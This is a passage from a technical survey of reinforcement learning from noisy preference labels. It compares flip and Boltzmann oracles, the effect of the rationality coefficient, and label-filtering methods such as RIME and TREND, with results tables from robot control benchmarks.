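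The fit still gets the order right but not the spacing. If A, B and C have true returns of 40, 39.9 and 12, it still places B halfway between A and C. With Boltzmann answers, the fitted gaps would be 0.1β between A and B and 27.9β between B and C. The gap between A and C would be their sum, so the fit would match all three pairs.

Xing shows that scores can reproduce a set of choice probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds of the choices add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. The log-odds of a choice are ln(p / (1 − p)), the same quantity as the fitted gap above. The flip oracle breaks this rule because its log-odds from A to B to C and back to A add up to 2.2 + 2.2 − 2.2 = 2.2. Boltzmann log-odds always cancel around a loop because they are differences in return multiplied by β. Xing also found that people's votes between language models on the website Chatbot Arena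 break the rule by more than chance would explain.

When no scores fit exactly, the result also depends on which pairs the learner asks about. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves this for Bradley–Terry reward models in general. In the example above, asking about A and C ten times as often as about each of the other pairs reduces the gap between neighbours from 1.63 to 1.18, although the oracle is unchanged.

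The reward model ranks three segments correctly however unevenly the learner spreads its questions, but it can rank four incorrectly. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, and the learner compares A with D, B with C, and C with D. Each comparison produces a fitted gap of 2.2, which puts A 2.2 above D and B 4.4 above D, so the reward model ranks B above A. Direct comparisons of A and B would correct this only if they were at least about 16% as frequent as each of the other three. Boltzmann answers to the original three comparisons would give the correct order without any direct comparison, because the fitted gap between A and D would be larger.

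This example is deliberately lopsided, and a benchmark run with thousands of random pairs has many more loops in its comparison graph to constrain the scores. The risk is probably greater when software selects the pairs, since it may cover some parts of the graph much more densely than others.

### A rationality coefficient needs a reward scale

A flip oracle's accuracy is set by its flip probability, but a Boltzmann oracle's accuracy also depends on the size of the rewards. At β = 1, a Boltzmann oracle makes only about one error in 22,000 answers when the two options differ in reward by 10.

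Gaps that wide can easily occur. Suppose one version of a walking robot earns a reward of 300 over an episode of 1,000 steps and another earns 500. Over 50 steps they average 15 and 25, so a typical pair has a gap of 10. Early in training, when every clip shows a robot on the floor, the gaps may be well below 1, and the same oracle chooses almost at random. Its error rate therefore changes during a run even though its setting stays the same.

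Multiplying every reward in a task by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged, but it turns a reward gap of 1 into a gap of 10 and makes the oracle nearly perfect. Lengthening segments to give the learner more context also makes the oracle more accurate. If one behaviour earns 0.1 more per step than another, a Boltzmann oracle with β = 1 is right 92% of the time on 25-step segments and 99.3% of the time on 50-step segments.

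SyntheticGatherer has the same problem by default. It draws answers from a softmax (here equivalent to the Bradley–Terry formula) with a temperature of 1 and no discounting. Temperature is the inverse of β, so this is equivalent to Stoc. To prevent numerical overflow, the program caps reward differences at 50, which leaves a minimum error probability of about 2 in 10²². With these defaults, the oracle almost never errs on a task with large rewards but labels nearly at random on a task with tiny ones. Setting the temperature to zero makes the answers deterministic, with ties labelled 0.5.

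Turning sampling off also removes the randomness, because the program then returns the probability itself instead of a choice. A gap of 1 produces the label 0.73, and the learner can recover the gap exactly from that single query. Such labels can be useful for testing a reward model, but they contain far more information than a judge's choice between two clips.

A simple remedy is to report how often the oracle was wrong. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reports that 33.6% of its 300,000 labels differ from the noiseless ones. If every pair had the same gap, that rate would mean β times the gap was about 0.7, so many of the gaps must have been small relative to this oracle's noise.

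Researchers can also choose the settings to produce a target error rate. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) simulates crowds of 7, 11 or 15 judges. Each judge has a β between 0.1 and 10, a flip rate of up to 20% and, in most cases, slight myopia that gives the end of a clip a little more weight. The researchers chose these ranges so that most error rates would fall between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study found in people.

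A flip oracle and a Boltzmann oracle can still differ in which pairs they get wrong, even when their overall error rates match. Suppose half the pairs have a return gap of 1 and half have a gap of 10. A Boltzmann oracle with β = 1 errs on 27% of the close pairs and almost none of the wide ones, or 13.4% overall. A flip oracle with ε = 0.134 makes as many errors, but half of them are on wide pairs. The average return lost per answer, counting correct answers as zero, is 0.13 for the Boltzmann oracle and 0.74 for the flip oracle.

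### When the learner assumes the wrong β

Much research on reward learning leaves β out of the learner's model, which amounts to setting it to 1. This is often harmless, because the oracle's answers depend only on β multiplied by the reward gap. If the oracle's β is 0.5 and the learner assumes 1, the fitted rewards are half their true size, and the best policy stays the same.

The assumption matters when something else determines the size of the rewards, such as a limit on the reward model's output or a prior belief about plausible values, or when the learner has few answers and must decide how far to trust them. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, using simulations in which an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles and the reward depends on the colours. The four colour values form a vector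 of length 1, so the learner cannot make up for a wrong β by rescaling the reward. The learner starts with a uniform belief over 1,000 possible reward functions and updates it by Bayes' rule after each of five answers from a simulated Boltzmann judge.

Ghosal and colleagues compared three learners. One fixed β at 1, one used the true value, and one used an estimate from a separate calibration phase. In that phase, the judge gave five answers for each of four known reward functions, and the estimate was the β that made those answers most probable. The researchers measured how much true reward an agent lost by optimising the average of the learner's final beliefs instead of the true reward itself.

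The learner with a fitted β did about as well as the one that knew the true value. The learner that used the default β of 1 did much worse when the judge was very noisy, and so less rational than the learner assumed, but the default did little harm when the judge was more rational than assumed. The pattern held for comparisons, demonstrations and "e-stops", in which the judge halts the agent partway along its path.

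Three propositions in the paper are meant to explain the asymmetry:

1. If the judge is perfectly rational, the true reward is among the rewards that make the answers most probable, whatever β the learner assumes.
2. As the assumed β increases, the learner becomes more confident in its conclusions.
3. If the judge makes a mistake, the probability of that answer under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β increases.

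The first proposition is too strong as stated, at least for comparisons. Suppose the true reward puts A ahead of B by 0.1, and another candidate puts A ahead by 1. A perfect judge picks A. With an assumed β of 1, that answer has a probability of 52.5% under the true reward and 73% under the other candidate, so the other candidate fits better. The proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula, which differs between the candidates. However, a weaker claim is enough for the argument. A perfect judge's answer always has a probability of at least one half under the true reward, so no single answer can count heavily against it.

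A mistaken answer counts more heavily against the true reward when the learner assumes a higher β. Suppose the learner is choosing between the true reward and its exact opposite, and begins 70% confident in the true one. The judge compares five pairs of options whose rewards differ by 1, and gets three wrong. A judge with an actual β of 0.1 is right only 52.5% of the time, so it gets most answers wrong in about 45% of such sets. The two right answers cancel two of the wrong ones, and the remaining wrong answer divides the learner's odds on the true reward by exp(β), using the β the learner assumes.

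| Assumed β | Belief in the true reward after three wrong answers and two right ones | Belief after five right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68% | 79% |
| 1 | 46% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 1.5% | over 99.9% |

With an assumed β of 0.1, the learner's estimate hardly changes and still favours the true reward. With a β of 1 or 5, it switches to the wrong one. If all five answers are right, assuming a β of 0.1 leaves the learner less confident than it should be, but it still makes the right choice. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side when no good estimate of β is available.

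That advice has limits, because underestimating β did increase the error when the researchers measured the distance between the learned and true colour values instead of the reward lost. Their explanation is that adding a constant to all rewards can increase this distance without changing behaviour. Another likely reason is that a cautious learner averages over many reward functions, which pulls the colour values towards zero even when their relative sizes are about right.

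Underestimating the judge's rationality can also do harm when the learner chooses what kind of feedback to request. In one simulation, the judge was much more rational in comparisons (β = 10) than in demonstrations (β = 0.1). A learner that assumed β = 1 for both kinds of feedback undervalued comparisons when choosing its queries, so it learned a worse reward.

Fitting β also requires answers based on a reward function that the researcher already knows. An oracle can easily provide these, but a person would have to be told to judge by an invented reward function, and might be more or less careful than when expressing a real preference. In a small study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult to give. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

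### When errors carry information

A learner can tell from Boltzmann errors whether a gamble is worthwhile, but not from perfect answers about single outcomes. In an example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), a safe action earns 0, and a risky action is equally likely to lead to a win or a loss worth −10. The gamble is worthwhile only if the win is worth more than 10, but a perfect oracle gives the same answers whether the win is worth 8 or 12.

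A 10% flip oracle can't settle it either, since it gives the correct answer 90% of the time in every case. A Boltzmann oracle with β = 0.1 can, because it prefers the safe outcome to the loss 73% of the time, but prefers the win to the safe outcome 69% of the time if the win is worth 8 and 77% if it is worth 12. The learner only has to check which of the two preferences the oracle expresses more consistently, and does not need to know β.

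The general reason, given in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), is that each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return, so the full set of probabilities determines every return up to a constant, and with it the best policy. Skalse and colleagues proved a version of this result and stress that it depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. In the gambling example, the learner would need roughly a thousand answers of each kind to tell 69% from 73% with reasonable confidence. At β = 1, the oracle would make about three errors in 10,000 on a win worth 8 and six in a million on a win worth 12. The probabilities would still determine the returns in principle, but the learner would almost never see an error from which to estimate them.

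Between too much noise and too little there is a best level for measuring a gap. The standard measure of how much one answer reveals about the size of a gap is the Fisher information, which for a Boltzmann oracle with known β is

β² · P(correct) · P(wrong)

When a logistic oracle with rationality β compares two segments, its answer gives the learner β²p(1 − p) of Fisher information about the reward gap, where p is the probability that it picks the better segment. For a gap of 1, this is 0.20 at β = 1, 0.44 at β = 2.4, and 0.005 at β = 10. The information peaks when β times the gap is about 2.4, where the oracle errs about 8% of the time. Reducing errors further makes the answers less useful for measuring the gap, but more reliable for identifying the better segment.

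*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that takes advantage of this. In the simulation, 21 teachers with known values of β between 0 and 4 compare restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they cater for vegans. Before each of 100 queries, the learner picks the teacher whose answer should most improve its estimate of how much each feature matters. Over 100 repetitions, this did better than always asking the most rational teacher, picking one at random, or always using a teacher with a β of 1.

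The software chose highly rational teachers at first, to find out which restaurants were better, and less rational ones later, to find out by how much. How much this helps probably depends on the reward scale. Cleanliness and spiciness run from 1 to 10 and their weights from −10 to 10, so two restaurants can easily differ in reward by 15 or more. With a gap of 15, a teacher with a β of 4 essentially never errs, and one with a β of 0.2 errs only 5% of the time. If rewards were smaller, the most rational teachers would make more errors on their own, and there would be less reason to consult the others.

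The learner of Barnett and colleagues knows each teacher's β, and this kind of knowledge is essential. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied its role in learning from demonstrations, where the learner watches someone act instead of asking for comparisons. They simulated people with biases such as excessive optimism, an illusion of control, and Boltzmann noise, in small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. The learner knew the type and strength of the bias. For every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses, the learner could infer the reward better at some strength of the bias than it could from perfectly rational behaviour.

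Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments with one state and two actions, the rational policy reveals nothing about the reward, while the Boltzmann policy identifies it completely. This can happen when one action is always better and only the margin is unknown. A rational person always takes the better action, but a Boltzmann person takes it with a probability that depends on the margin. The proof assumes that the learner knows that probability exactly, which would take unlimited observations.

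Systematic errors can also be informative. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver choosing how to merge into traffic under four possible reward functions. A driver that planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so its behaviour revealed almost nothing about its reward function. A driver that planned only three steps ahead, and so ignored later rewards, left the road to overtake when it valued speed enough and merged otherwise. Its behaviour provided about half the information needed to identify the reward function.

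These benefits disappeared when the learner had the wrong model. If it treated every bias as Boltzmann noise, it could end up with worse beliefs than it had before seeing any behaviour. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength was often good enough.

A learner with the correct noise model can learn more from noisy comparisons than from perfect ones only if the chance of an error depends on the reward. A flip oracle's errors do not depend on it, so even a learner that knows the exact flip rate learns no more from the oracle's answers than from perfect ones, and it needs extra queries to average out the errors. B-Pref's learners have the correct model for Stoc but not for Mistake. Lee and colleagues found that both kinds of noise often reduced performance, so having the correct model was not enough to make noisy answers better than perfect ones at their query budgets.

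## How much random error can reward learning withstand?

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues ran the first systematic tests of random error. They compared two noisy oracles with oracles that never prefer the worse segment. The Mistake oracle flips 10% of its labels, and the Stoc oracle makes Boltzmann errors with β = 1. The agents learned two walking tasks, Walker and Quadruped, from 500 to 2,000 labels, and two robot-arm tasks, Button Press and Sweep Into, from 10,000 or 20,000.

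Lee and colleagues trained the agents with PEBBLE and with PrefPPO, their updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. Both algorithms did fairly well with correct labels but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. PEBBLE scored higher than PrefPPO in most settings, especially on the robot arm. The results do not include how often Stoc's labels were wrong, so only the Mistake results show the effect of a known error rate.

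Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, a common remedy that trains the reward model towards a 95% chance for the segment the oracle picked, instead of 100%. With 500 labels from the Mistake oracle on Walker, this improved PEBBLE only slightly, probably because smoothing treats right and wrong labels alike. For example, if the reward model correctly gives segment A a 95% chance and the oracle mistakenly picks B, the slope of the loss is 0.95 without smoothing and 0.90 with it, so the wrong label affects the reward model almost as much as before.

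### The information in a noisy answer

Information theory gives a measure of what flips cost. If the learner considers both answers equally likely before it asks, a perfect answer carries one bit of information. An answer from an oracle with flip rate ε carries

1 − H(ε), where H(ε) = −ε · log₂ ε − (1 − ε) · log₂(1 − ε)

| Flip rate | Bits per answer | Answers that carry one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
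| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 |
| 45% | 0.007 | 138 |

When the error rate is close to 50%, the information in each answer shrinks with the square of the rate's distance from 50%, so going from 40% to 45% errors quadruples the number of answers needed. Similarly, repeating a question and taking the majority answer gives 99% reliability with five answers at a 10% error rate, but requires about 130 at 40%.

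Measured losses follow this curve only loosely. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained PEBBLE at several flip rates with a fixed number of labels. The table shows the average return for the walking tasks and the success rate for the robot-arm tasks, over five runs each. The results without flips come from a separate experiment, presumably with the same label budgets.

| Task | Labels | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
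|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 877 | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | 620 | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 100% | 93% | 22% | 18% |
| Hammer | 20,000 | 37% | 37% | 20% | 16% |

A flip rate of 10% removes nearly half the information from each label. It also halved the return on Quadruped, but it took only 15% off Walker and 7 points off Button Press. (The Hammer results vary too much between runs to show anything at this rate.)

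Random errors can do less harm than the information measure suggests, because an agent does not need all the information in the labels. If 10,000 perfect labels are more than enough to learn to press a button, losing half the information may do little harm. Pairs of segments also overlap in the states they cover, so a reward model can average out some of the errors. A policy can also be good even if the learned reward is only roughly right.

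The loss can also be larger, partly because the formula assumes a learner that knows the flip rate and makes the best use of every answer. PEBBLE treats every label as correct, and a neural network can memorise the wrong ones. The formula also assumes that both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the learner is already 90% sure that A is better, a perfect answer provides 0.47 bits on average and an answer with a 10% chance of being flipped provides 0.21, so the flips remove 55% of the information instead of 47%.

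Errors can also build up through the training loop. A bad reward model trains a bad policy, which then produces less useful clips for the next round of questions. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the learned reward is off by δ per step on average, the agent's estimates of long-term value can be off by up to δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With the usual γ of 0.99, that is 100 times δ. This bound is a worst case, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

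### RIME: dropping and reversing suspect labels

Cheng and colleagues designed RIME to find the wrong labels during training. It relies on an observation from research on image classifiers and other neural networks, which tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. A label that conflicts strongly with the reward model's prediction is therefore more likely to be wrong. RIME adds the following steps to PEBBLE:

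1. Before any questions, the agent explores with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, as in PEBBLE. RIME also trains the reward model to predict this bonus. It then carries the policy, the value estimates and the reward model into the main training, whereas PEBBLE keeps only the policy.
2. After each batch of questions, the software computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between every stored label and the reward model's prediction. For a label that names a winner, this is −ln of the probability that the model gave to that winner. A label has a divergence of 0.1 if the model gave it a 90% chance, and 2.3 if the model gave it 10%.
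3. The software keeps the labels whose divergence is below a lower threshold.
4. It reverses the labels whose divergence is above 3 · ln 10, or about 6.9. The reward model gave these less than one chance in 1,000.
5. It leaves out the labels in between and trains the reward model on the rest. The omitted labels stay in storage and can return later if the predictions change.

The lower threshold changes during training:

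threshold = −ln ρ + 0.5 · ρ + w · s

Here ρ is the largest divergence among the labels used in the previous round, s is the standard deviation of the divergences, and w is a weight that falls from 3 to 1. The first two terms come from a short proof. For example, if every correct label has a divergence of at most 0.3, the reward model gives the right answer at least a 74% chance on every pair. The wrong answer then has at most a 26% chance, so a flipped label must have a divergence of at least 1.35. The last term adds some leeway, because an improving agent produces clips that the reward model was not trained on and may score wrongly.

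The proof separates right labels from wrong ones only if ρ is below ln 2, or about 0.69, so the reward model must already favour the better segment in every correctly labelled pair. Real training does not guarantee this. A model that is wrong may discard correct labels and then become more confident in its mistake. On Walker with 30% flips, the threshold settled at about 0.97, so the software kept any label that the model gave at least a 38% chance of being right. On Button Press it settled at 0.71, or 49%, which amounts to keeping the labels that the model agrees with.

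The starting point therefore matters. On Walker with 1,000 labels, 30% of them flipped, PEBBLE scored 431. Adding only the pre-trained reward model raised this to 483, adding only the two thresholds raised it to 457, and the full method scored 741. A fixed lower threshold did much worse than the changing one, scoring between 98 and 468 across the five values Cheng and colleagues tried.

### How RIME's results depend on the error rate

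In the main experiments, which cover five flip rates up to 30% with ten runs each, RIME clearly beat PEBBLE on five of six tasks. Its average success rate was 86% on Button Press, compared with 50% for PEBBLE, and 52% on Sweep Into, compared with 19%. The two methods tied on Cheetah, a running task. Three methods designed to need fewer labels did worse than PEBBLE on all six tasks. One of them, SURF, averaged 211 on Walker, compared with 692 for PEBBLE. SURF trains partly on labels from its own reward model, so it probably multiplies any errors.

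These averages understate the harm from noise, because Cheng and colleagues doubled the number of labels once the flip rate reached 20%, and on Hammer they quadrupled it at 30%. Their additional tests vary the flip rate and the number of labels separately, which allows a comparison of runs whose labels carried similar amounts of information. In the table below, information is the number of labels multiplied by 1 − H(ε).

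| Task | Labels | Flip rate | Information (bits) | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 10% | 266 | 749 | 909 |
| Walker | 1,000 | 20% | 278 | 656 | 894 |
| Walker | 500 | 20% | 139 | 490 | 806 |
| Walker | 1,000 | 30% | 119 | 431 | 741 |
| Walker | 500 | 30% | 59 | 230 | 493 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 10% | 5,310 | 93% | 99.9% |
| Button Press | 20,000 | 20% | 5,561 | 26% | 93% |
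| Button Press | 10,000 | 20% | 2,781 | 22% | 92% |
| Button Press | 20,000 | 30% | 2,374 | 22% | 80% |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 30% | 1,187 | 18% | 39% |

On Walker, runs with similar amounts of information ended with similar returns under either method, given standard deviations of 80 to about 250. Doubling the labels roughly made up for an extra ten points of error. RIME shows much the same pattern on Button Press, but PEBBLE's success rate fell from 93% to 26% even though the 20,000 labels carried slightly more information than before. A shortage of information therefore cannot explain PEBBLE's failure, and RIME's 93% success rate shows that the labels were good enough to learn from.

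RIME can also tolerate only a limited amount of error. With 40% of labels flipped on Walker, it earned a return of 498 from 1,000 labels, 501 from 5,000 and 555 from 10,000, so ten times as many labels helped only slightly. The 10,000 labels carry about 290 bits of information, and that much was enough for a return of around 900 at the lower flip rates. Cheng and colleagues consider RIME to have failed at a flip rate of 45% on Walker and 40% on Cheetah.

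The divergences suggest why. Suppose the reward model has learned to match the oracle's answers on average. When 30% of labels are flipped, it gives the better segment a 70% chance of being preferred, so correct labels have a divergence of 0.36 and flipped ones 1.20. A threshold of 0.97 separates them. When 40% are flipped, the divergences are 0.51 and 0.92, both below the threshold, so no labels are filtered out.

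Simpler filters achieve part of RIME's improvement. Cheng and colleagues also combined PEBBLE with several methods from image classification and other supervised learning, and tested them with 30% of the labels flipped. One of these, adaptive denoising training, drops a growing share of the labels with the highest loss. It reached 74% on Button Press, compared with 80% for RIME and 22% for plain PEBBLE. It nearly equalled RIME on Quadruped, but on Walker it earned 572 against RIME's 741. However, the researchers had capped the share of dropped labels at 30%, the true flip rate, which someone with real labels would not know. Label smoothing again made almost no difference.

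All these filters depend on wrong labels standing out from a pattern that most labels share, so they are well suited to random flips. Errors that depend on the pair being compared can form their own pattern, and Li and colleagues found that several kinds of these errors were often harder to learn from than random flips.

### TREND: three reward models and a few demonstrations

Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *TREND*, address the risk that a reward model confirms its own mistakes. PEBBLE and RIME already train three reward models and combine their predictions. TREND uses the three to check one another's labels:

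1. The three models start with different random weights and receive the training pairs in different orders, so they make different mistakes.
2. For each batch of labels, each model computes its loss on every pair, and the software selects the 60% of pairs with the lowest loss.
3. Model 1's selection goes to model 2 for training, model 2's goes to model 3, and model 3's goes to model 1.

On Hammer with 40% flips, about 80% of the selected labels were correct, compared with 60% of all labels. When each model trained on its own selection instead, the agents did worse, although still better than with PEBBLE. The selected labels are probably less useful than labels from an oracle with 20% flips, even though about the same share are correct, because a reward model already predicts the selected pairs well and so learns less from them.

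TREND also uses one expert demonstration for Button Press, two for Drawer Open and three for Hammer. The agent first learns to imitate them, which replaces PEBBLE's exploration phase. During the main training, the demonstrations' share of each batch used to update the policy falls from half to a quarter over the first 50,000 timesteps. The agent continues to imitate them while it learns from the reward model.

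With 40% flips, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three tasks. PEBBLE and RIME did much worse at every flip rate from 20% to 40%, even when Huang and colleagues gave them the same demonstrations. An ablation on Button Press with 40% flips separates the contributions:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| PEBBLE | complete failure |
| PEBBLE with one demonstration | better, but still weak |
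| Three-model selection alone | about 40% |
| Three-model selection with one demonstration | about 90% |

The demonstration bypasses the noisy oracle by showing the agent a complete solution, and it leads the agent to produce more relevant clips for comparison. The 90% result therefore measures how well an agent can learn from bad labels plus a small amount of reliable help. The 40% result better indicates what the labels alone can support.

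TREND keeps 60% of the labels, which also happens to be the share that are correct at a flip rate of 40%. At a flip rate of 20%, 80% of the labels are correct, so keeping 60% discards at least a quarter of the correct ones. Huang and colleagues found that keeping anywhere from 50% to 65% worked reasonably well on Hammer, with some decline at the ends of that range, and they advise matching the share kept to the estimated proportion of correct labels.

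More recent work on robust methods includes *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) and *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, which deals with several experts of differing reliability. Ghosh and colleagues used RIME's thresholds to decide which pairs ROVED may send to an oracle. No filter can help once half the labels are wrong at random. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), every preference-based method performed worse on four Quadruped tasks as the error rate approached 50%, and the paper's new method lost much of its lead.

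### Where the usual error rates come from

Christiano and colleagues used the 10% figure in 2017, but as the rate at which the learner assumes answers are random, which is equivalent to 5% flips. Lee and colleagues tested smoothed labels that express the same assumption, which they credit to the 2017 paper and to a 2018 study of Atari games by Ibarz and colleagues. Lee and colleagues give no measurement of human error to support Mistake's higher error rate, and it is unclear whether they adapted it from the earlier assumption or chose a round number.

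Later papers have adopted 10% as a standard allowance for human error. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) gave its oracle a 10% error rate to imitate human instructors' mistakes, again without a source for the number. Its method adds written explanations to comparisons, and on two simulated robot tasks it learned faster from 200 queries than the standard method did from 400. Testing at a single error rate can make the oracle a little more realistic, but it does not show how performance changes with noise. On Button Press, for example, PEBBLE's success rate fell from 93% at 10% flips to 22% at 20%.

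Papers on robustness test a range of error rates, often taken from one another. Cheng and colleagues used B-Pref's flipping procedure and raised the rate to 30%, with some tests up to 50%. Huang and colleagues tested rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, citing RIME for the procedure. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses the same three rates for language models.

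Some evidence supports rates this high. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model from 2024, compare clips of the Drawer Open task, and 36.4% of its labels were wrong. On Hammer and Button Press the error rate reached 50%, and both TREND and the baseline performed poorly. *Crowd-PrefRL* bases its simulated crowds on human error rates of 12% to 37%, which would also make 10% optimistic.

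Some recent papers mix several kinds of error, so the error rates they report are not flip rates. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, present PREC, which groups users with similar tastes and pools their labels so that individual errors matter less. They tested it with 30 simulated users, who rated single clips as good or bad, and with noise that altered 16% or 28% of the labels. Each label received one of B-Pref's five faults at random: a Boltzmann error, late-weighted myopia, a flip, a skip or a tie. At the 16% level, flips applied to a fifth of the labels and changed 10% of those, or 2% of all labels.

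Boltzmann errors account for much more of the 16%. Each clip has a score between 0 and 1, and a noise-free user calls it good if the score is above 0.5. With β = 1, even a clip with a perfect score has only a 62% chance of the right label, so at least 38% of the labels subject to Boltzmann errors are wrong. These make up at least 7.6% of all labels, or nearly half of those altered. PREC kept most of its advantage over other methods at both noise levels, but the result isn't directly comparable with RIME's or TREND's at a similar percentage.

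## What changes when errors depend on the pair being compared?

People, unlike a flip oracle, make more mistakes on difficult pairs. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) compared human answers with the ground-truth reward on 1.5-second clips of simulated robots, and found more errors as the difference in return shrank. The researchers themselves gave the answers, 60 at each size of difference, and people less familiar with the tasks might well do worse. Errors can also depend on what a picture shows. In *Human-annotated label noise and their impact on ConvNets* (2023), people sorting aerial images made fewer mistakes on aeroplanes than on almost any other category, and unusually many on certain pictures.

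Disagreement sampling selects more pairs with similar returns. Mu and colleagues show why: reward models with random errors of the same size disagree most when the true returns are close. To test the effect, they wrote an oracle that guesses when two clips come from episodes with similar returns and otherwise answers correctly. In the noisiest setting, "similar" meant within 30% of the recent average return. The oracle could distinguish only 24% to 36% of the pairs that disagreement sampling chose. It guessed on the rest, and half of all guesses are wrong, so roughly 32% to 38% of its labels must have been errors.

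### A noise function for pairs

Li and colleagues put errors of this kind into a general form in January 2026. Their noise function gives the probability that the judge reverses the correct label for a particular pair of segments, τ1 and τ2:

N(τ1, τ2) = P(y ≠ y* | y*, φ(τ1), φ(τ2))

Here y is the judge's label, y* is the correct one, and φ extracts the features of a segment that affect the judge's accuracy. The noisy judge then prefers τ1 with probability

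T(τ1 preferred) · (1 − N) + T(τ2 preferred) · N

where T is the perfect oracle's probability, either 0 or 1. A constant N gives an ordinary flip oracle, and N = 1 / (1 + exp(β · gap)) gives a Boltzmann oracle. Li and colleagues call errors feature-dependent when N varies with the pair, and they propose several versions.

Similarity noise makes the judge more likely to mislabel pairs of segments that look alike. One version sets the probability of a wrong label to N = min(1, 1/D²), where D is the distance between the two segments' states and actions, so the judge always mislabels pairs less than one unit apart. Another version measures the distance after a neural network called a variational autoencoder (VAE) has compressed each segment into a few hundred numbers.

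Magnitude noise affects pairs that differ greatly in some physical quantity, such as the torque in a robot's joints, on the theory that unstable-looking movement is hard to judge. The formula is

N = σ(log(1 + |Δ|) · sign(Δ))

where σ is the logistic function and Δ is the first segment's average torque minus the second's. As written, swapping the segments changes N to 1 − N, although the general definition requires N to be the same in either order. The description of the experiments is simpler: the oracle flips labels on pairs with large differences in torque.

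Margin noise always reverses the preference labels on the pairs that the learner's own reward model scores as closest, until the share of reversed labels reaches the chosen noise rate. These pairs may not be close in true return, especially early in training, and they change as the reward model learns. A human judge would not know which pairs they were, so margin noise is better understood as a stress test than as a model of a person.

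Hybrid noise ranks pairs by a weighted average of two scores, one for similarity or magnitude and one for the reward model's uncertainty, and flips the labels of the highest-ranked pairs. Li and colleagues also built an adversarial version to target RIME, a method that drops labels that conflict with the reward model's predictions. This version uses the ground truth to find pairs where the wrong label would conflict least with those predictions.

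### Structured noise was often harder, but not always

In their main experiments, Li and colleagues trained RIME on three simulated locomotion tasks from the DMControl suite, with 1,000 labels for Walker and HalfCheetah and 4,000 for Quadruped. They tested uniform flips and eight structured variants at noise rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, with five runs each. The table shows the average final return and the standard deviation between runs for some of the settings.

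| Noise | Walker, 10% | Walker, 40% | HalfCheetah, 10% | HalfCheetah, 40% | Quadruped, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | 848 ± 99 | 120 ± 104 | 652 ± 84 | 309 ± 102 | 575 ± 270 |
| Distance | 777 ± 139 | 360 ± 166 | 585 ± 81 | 270 ± 161 | 443 ± 134 |
| VAE distance | 884 ± 163 | 94 ± 90 | 601 ± 66 | 212 ± 107 | 402 ± 274 |
| Magnitude | 905 ± 98 | 271 ± 221 | 642 ± 65 | 114 ± 68 | 568 ± 168 |
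| Margin | 918 ± 65 | 113 ± 125 | 550 ± 222 | 2 ± 5 | 460 ± 240 |
| Distance hybrid | 762 ± 134 | 170 ± 170 | 562 ± 89 | 0.04 ± 0.08 | 326 ± 179 |
| Magnitude hybrid | 728 ± 98 | 90 ± 64 | 522 ± 197 | 79 ± 73 | 478 ± 161 |
| Adversarial | 898 ± 84 | 217 ± 112 | 565 ± 151 | 26 ± 36 | 508 ± 228 |

At 10% noise, RIME scored lower under structured noise than under uniform flips in 20 of 24 comparisons (83%). The share was 46% at 20% noise, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. The task mattered more than the noise rate. RIME scored lower under structured noise in 30 of 32 comparisons on HalfCheetah and 24 of 32 on Quadruped, but only 11 of 32 on Walker.

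The 83% figure counts any difference in average return, however small. For example, magnitude noise counts as harder on Quadruped because its average return was 568, compared with 575 under uniform noise, although the runs varied by hundreds of points. None of the 20 differences at 10% noise is as large as twice its standard error. The eight comparisons on each task also share the same five uniform runs, so a lucky set of uniform runs would make every variant look harder. The evidence is much stronger at 40% noise on HalfCheetah, where average return was 309 under uniform flips and nearly zero under the distance hybrid.

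Returns were lower under the magnitude hybrid than under uniform flips in all 12 settings, the most consistent result of any variant. But Li and colleagues tried several weightings for the hybrid and chose one separately for each setting, which favours it in the comparison. PEBBLE, which has no filter for wrong labels, also did worse under this hybrid than under uniform flips in 11 of 12 settings.

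Some structured errors were easier to learn from than uniform flips. On Walker at 40% noise, RIME's return was three times as high under distance noise as under uniform flips. Li and colleagues suggest that similar segments tend to have similar rewards, so confusing them does less damage. Magnitude noise was often easier too, perhaps because the mislabelled pairs all have large torque differences, which RIME can learn to recognise. On the robot-arm task Button Press at 40% noise, RIME's return was 2,907 under magnitude noise, 1,238 under uniform flips and 68 under margin noise.

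### When the filter makes things worse

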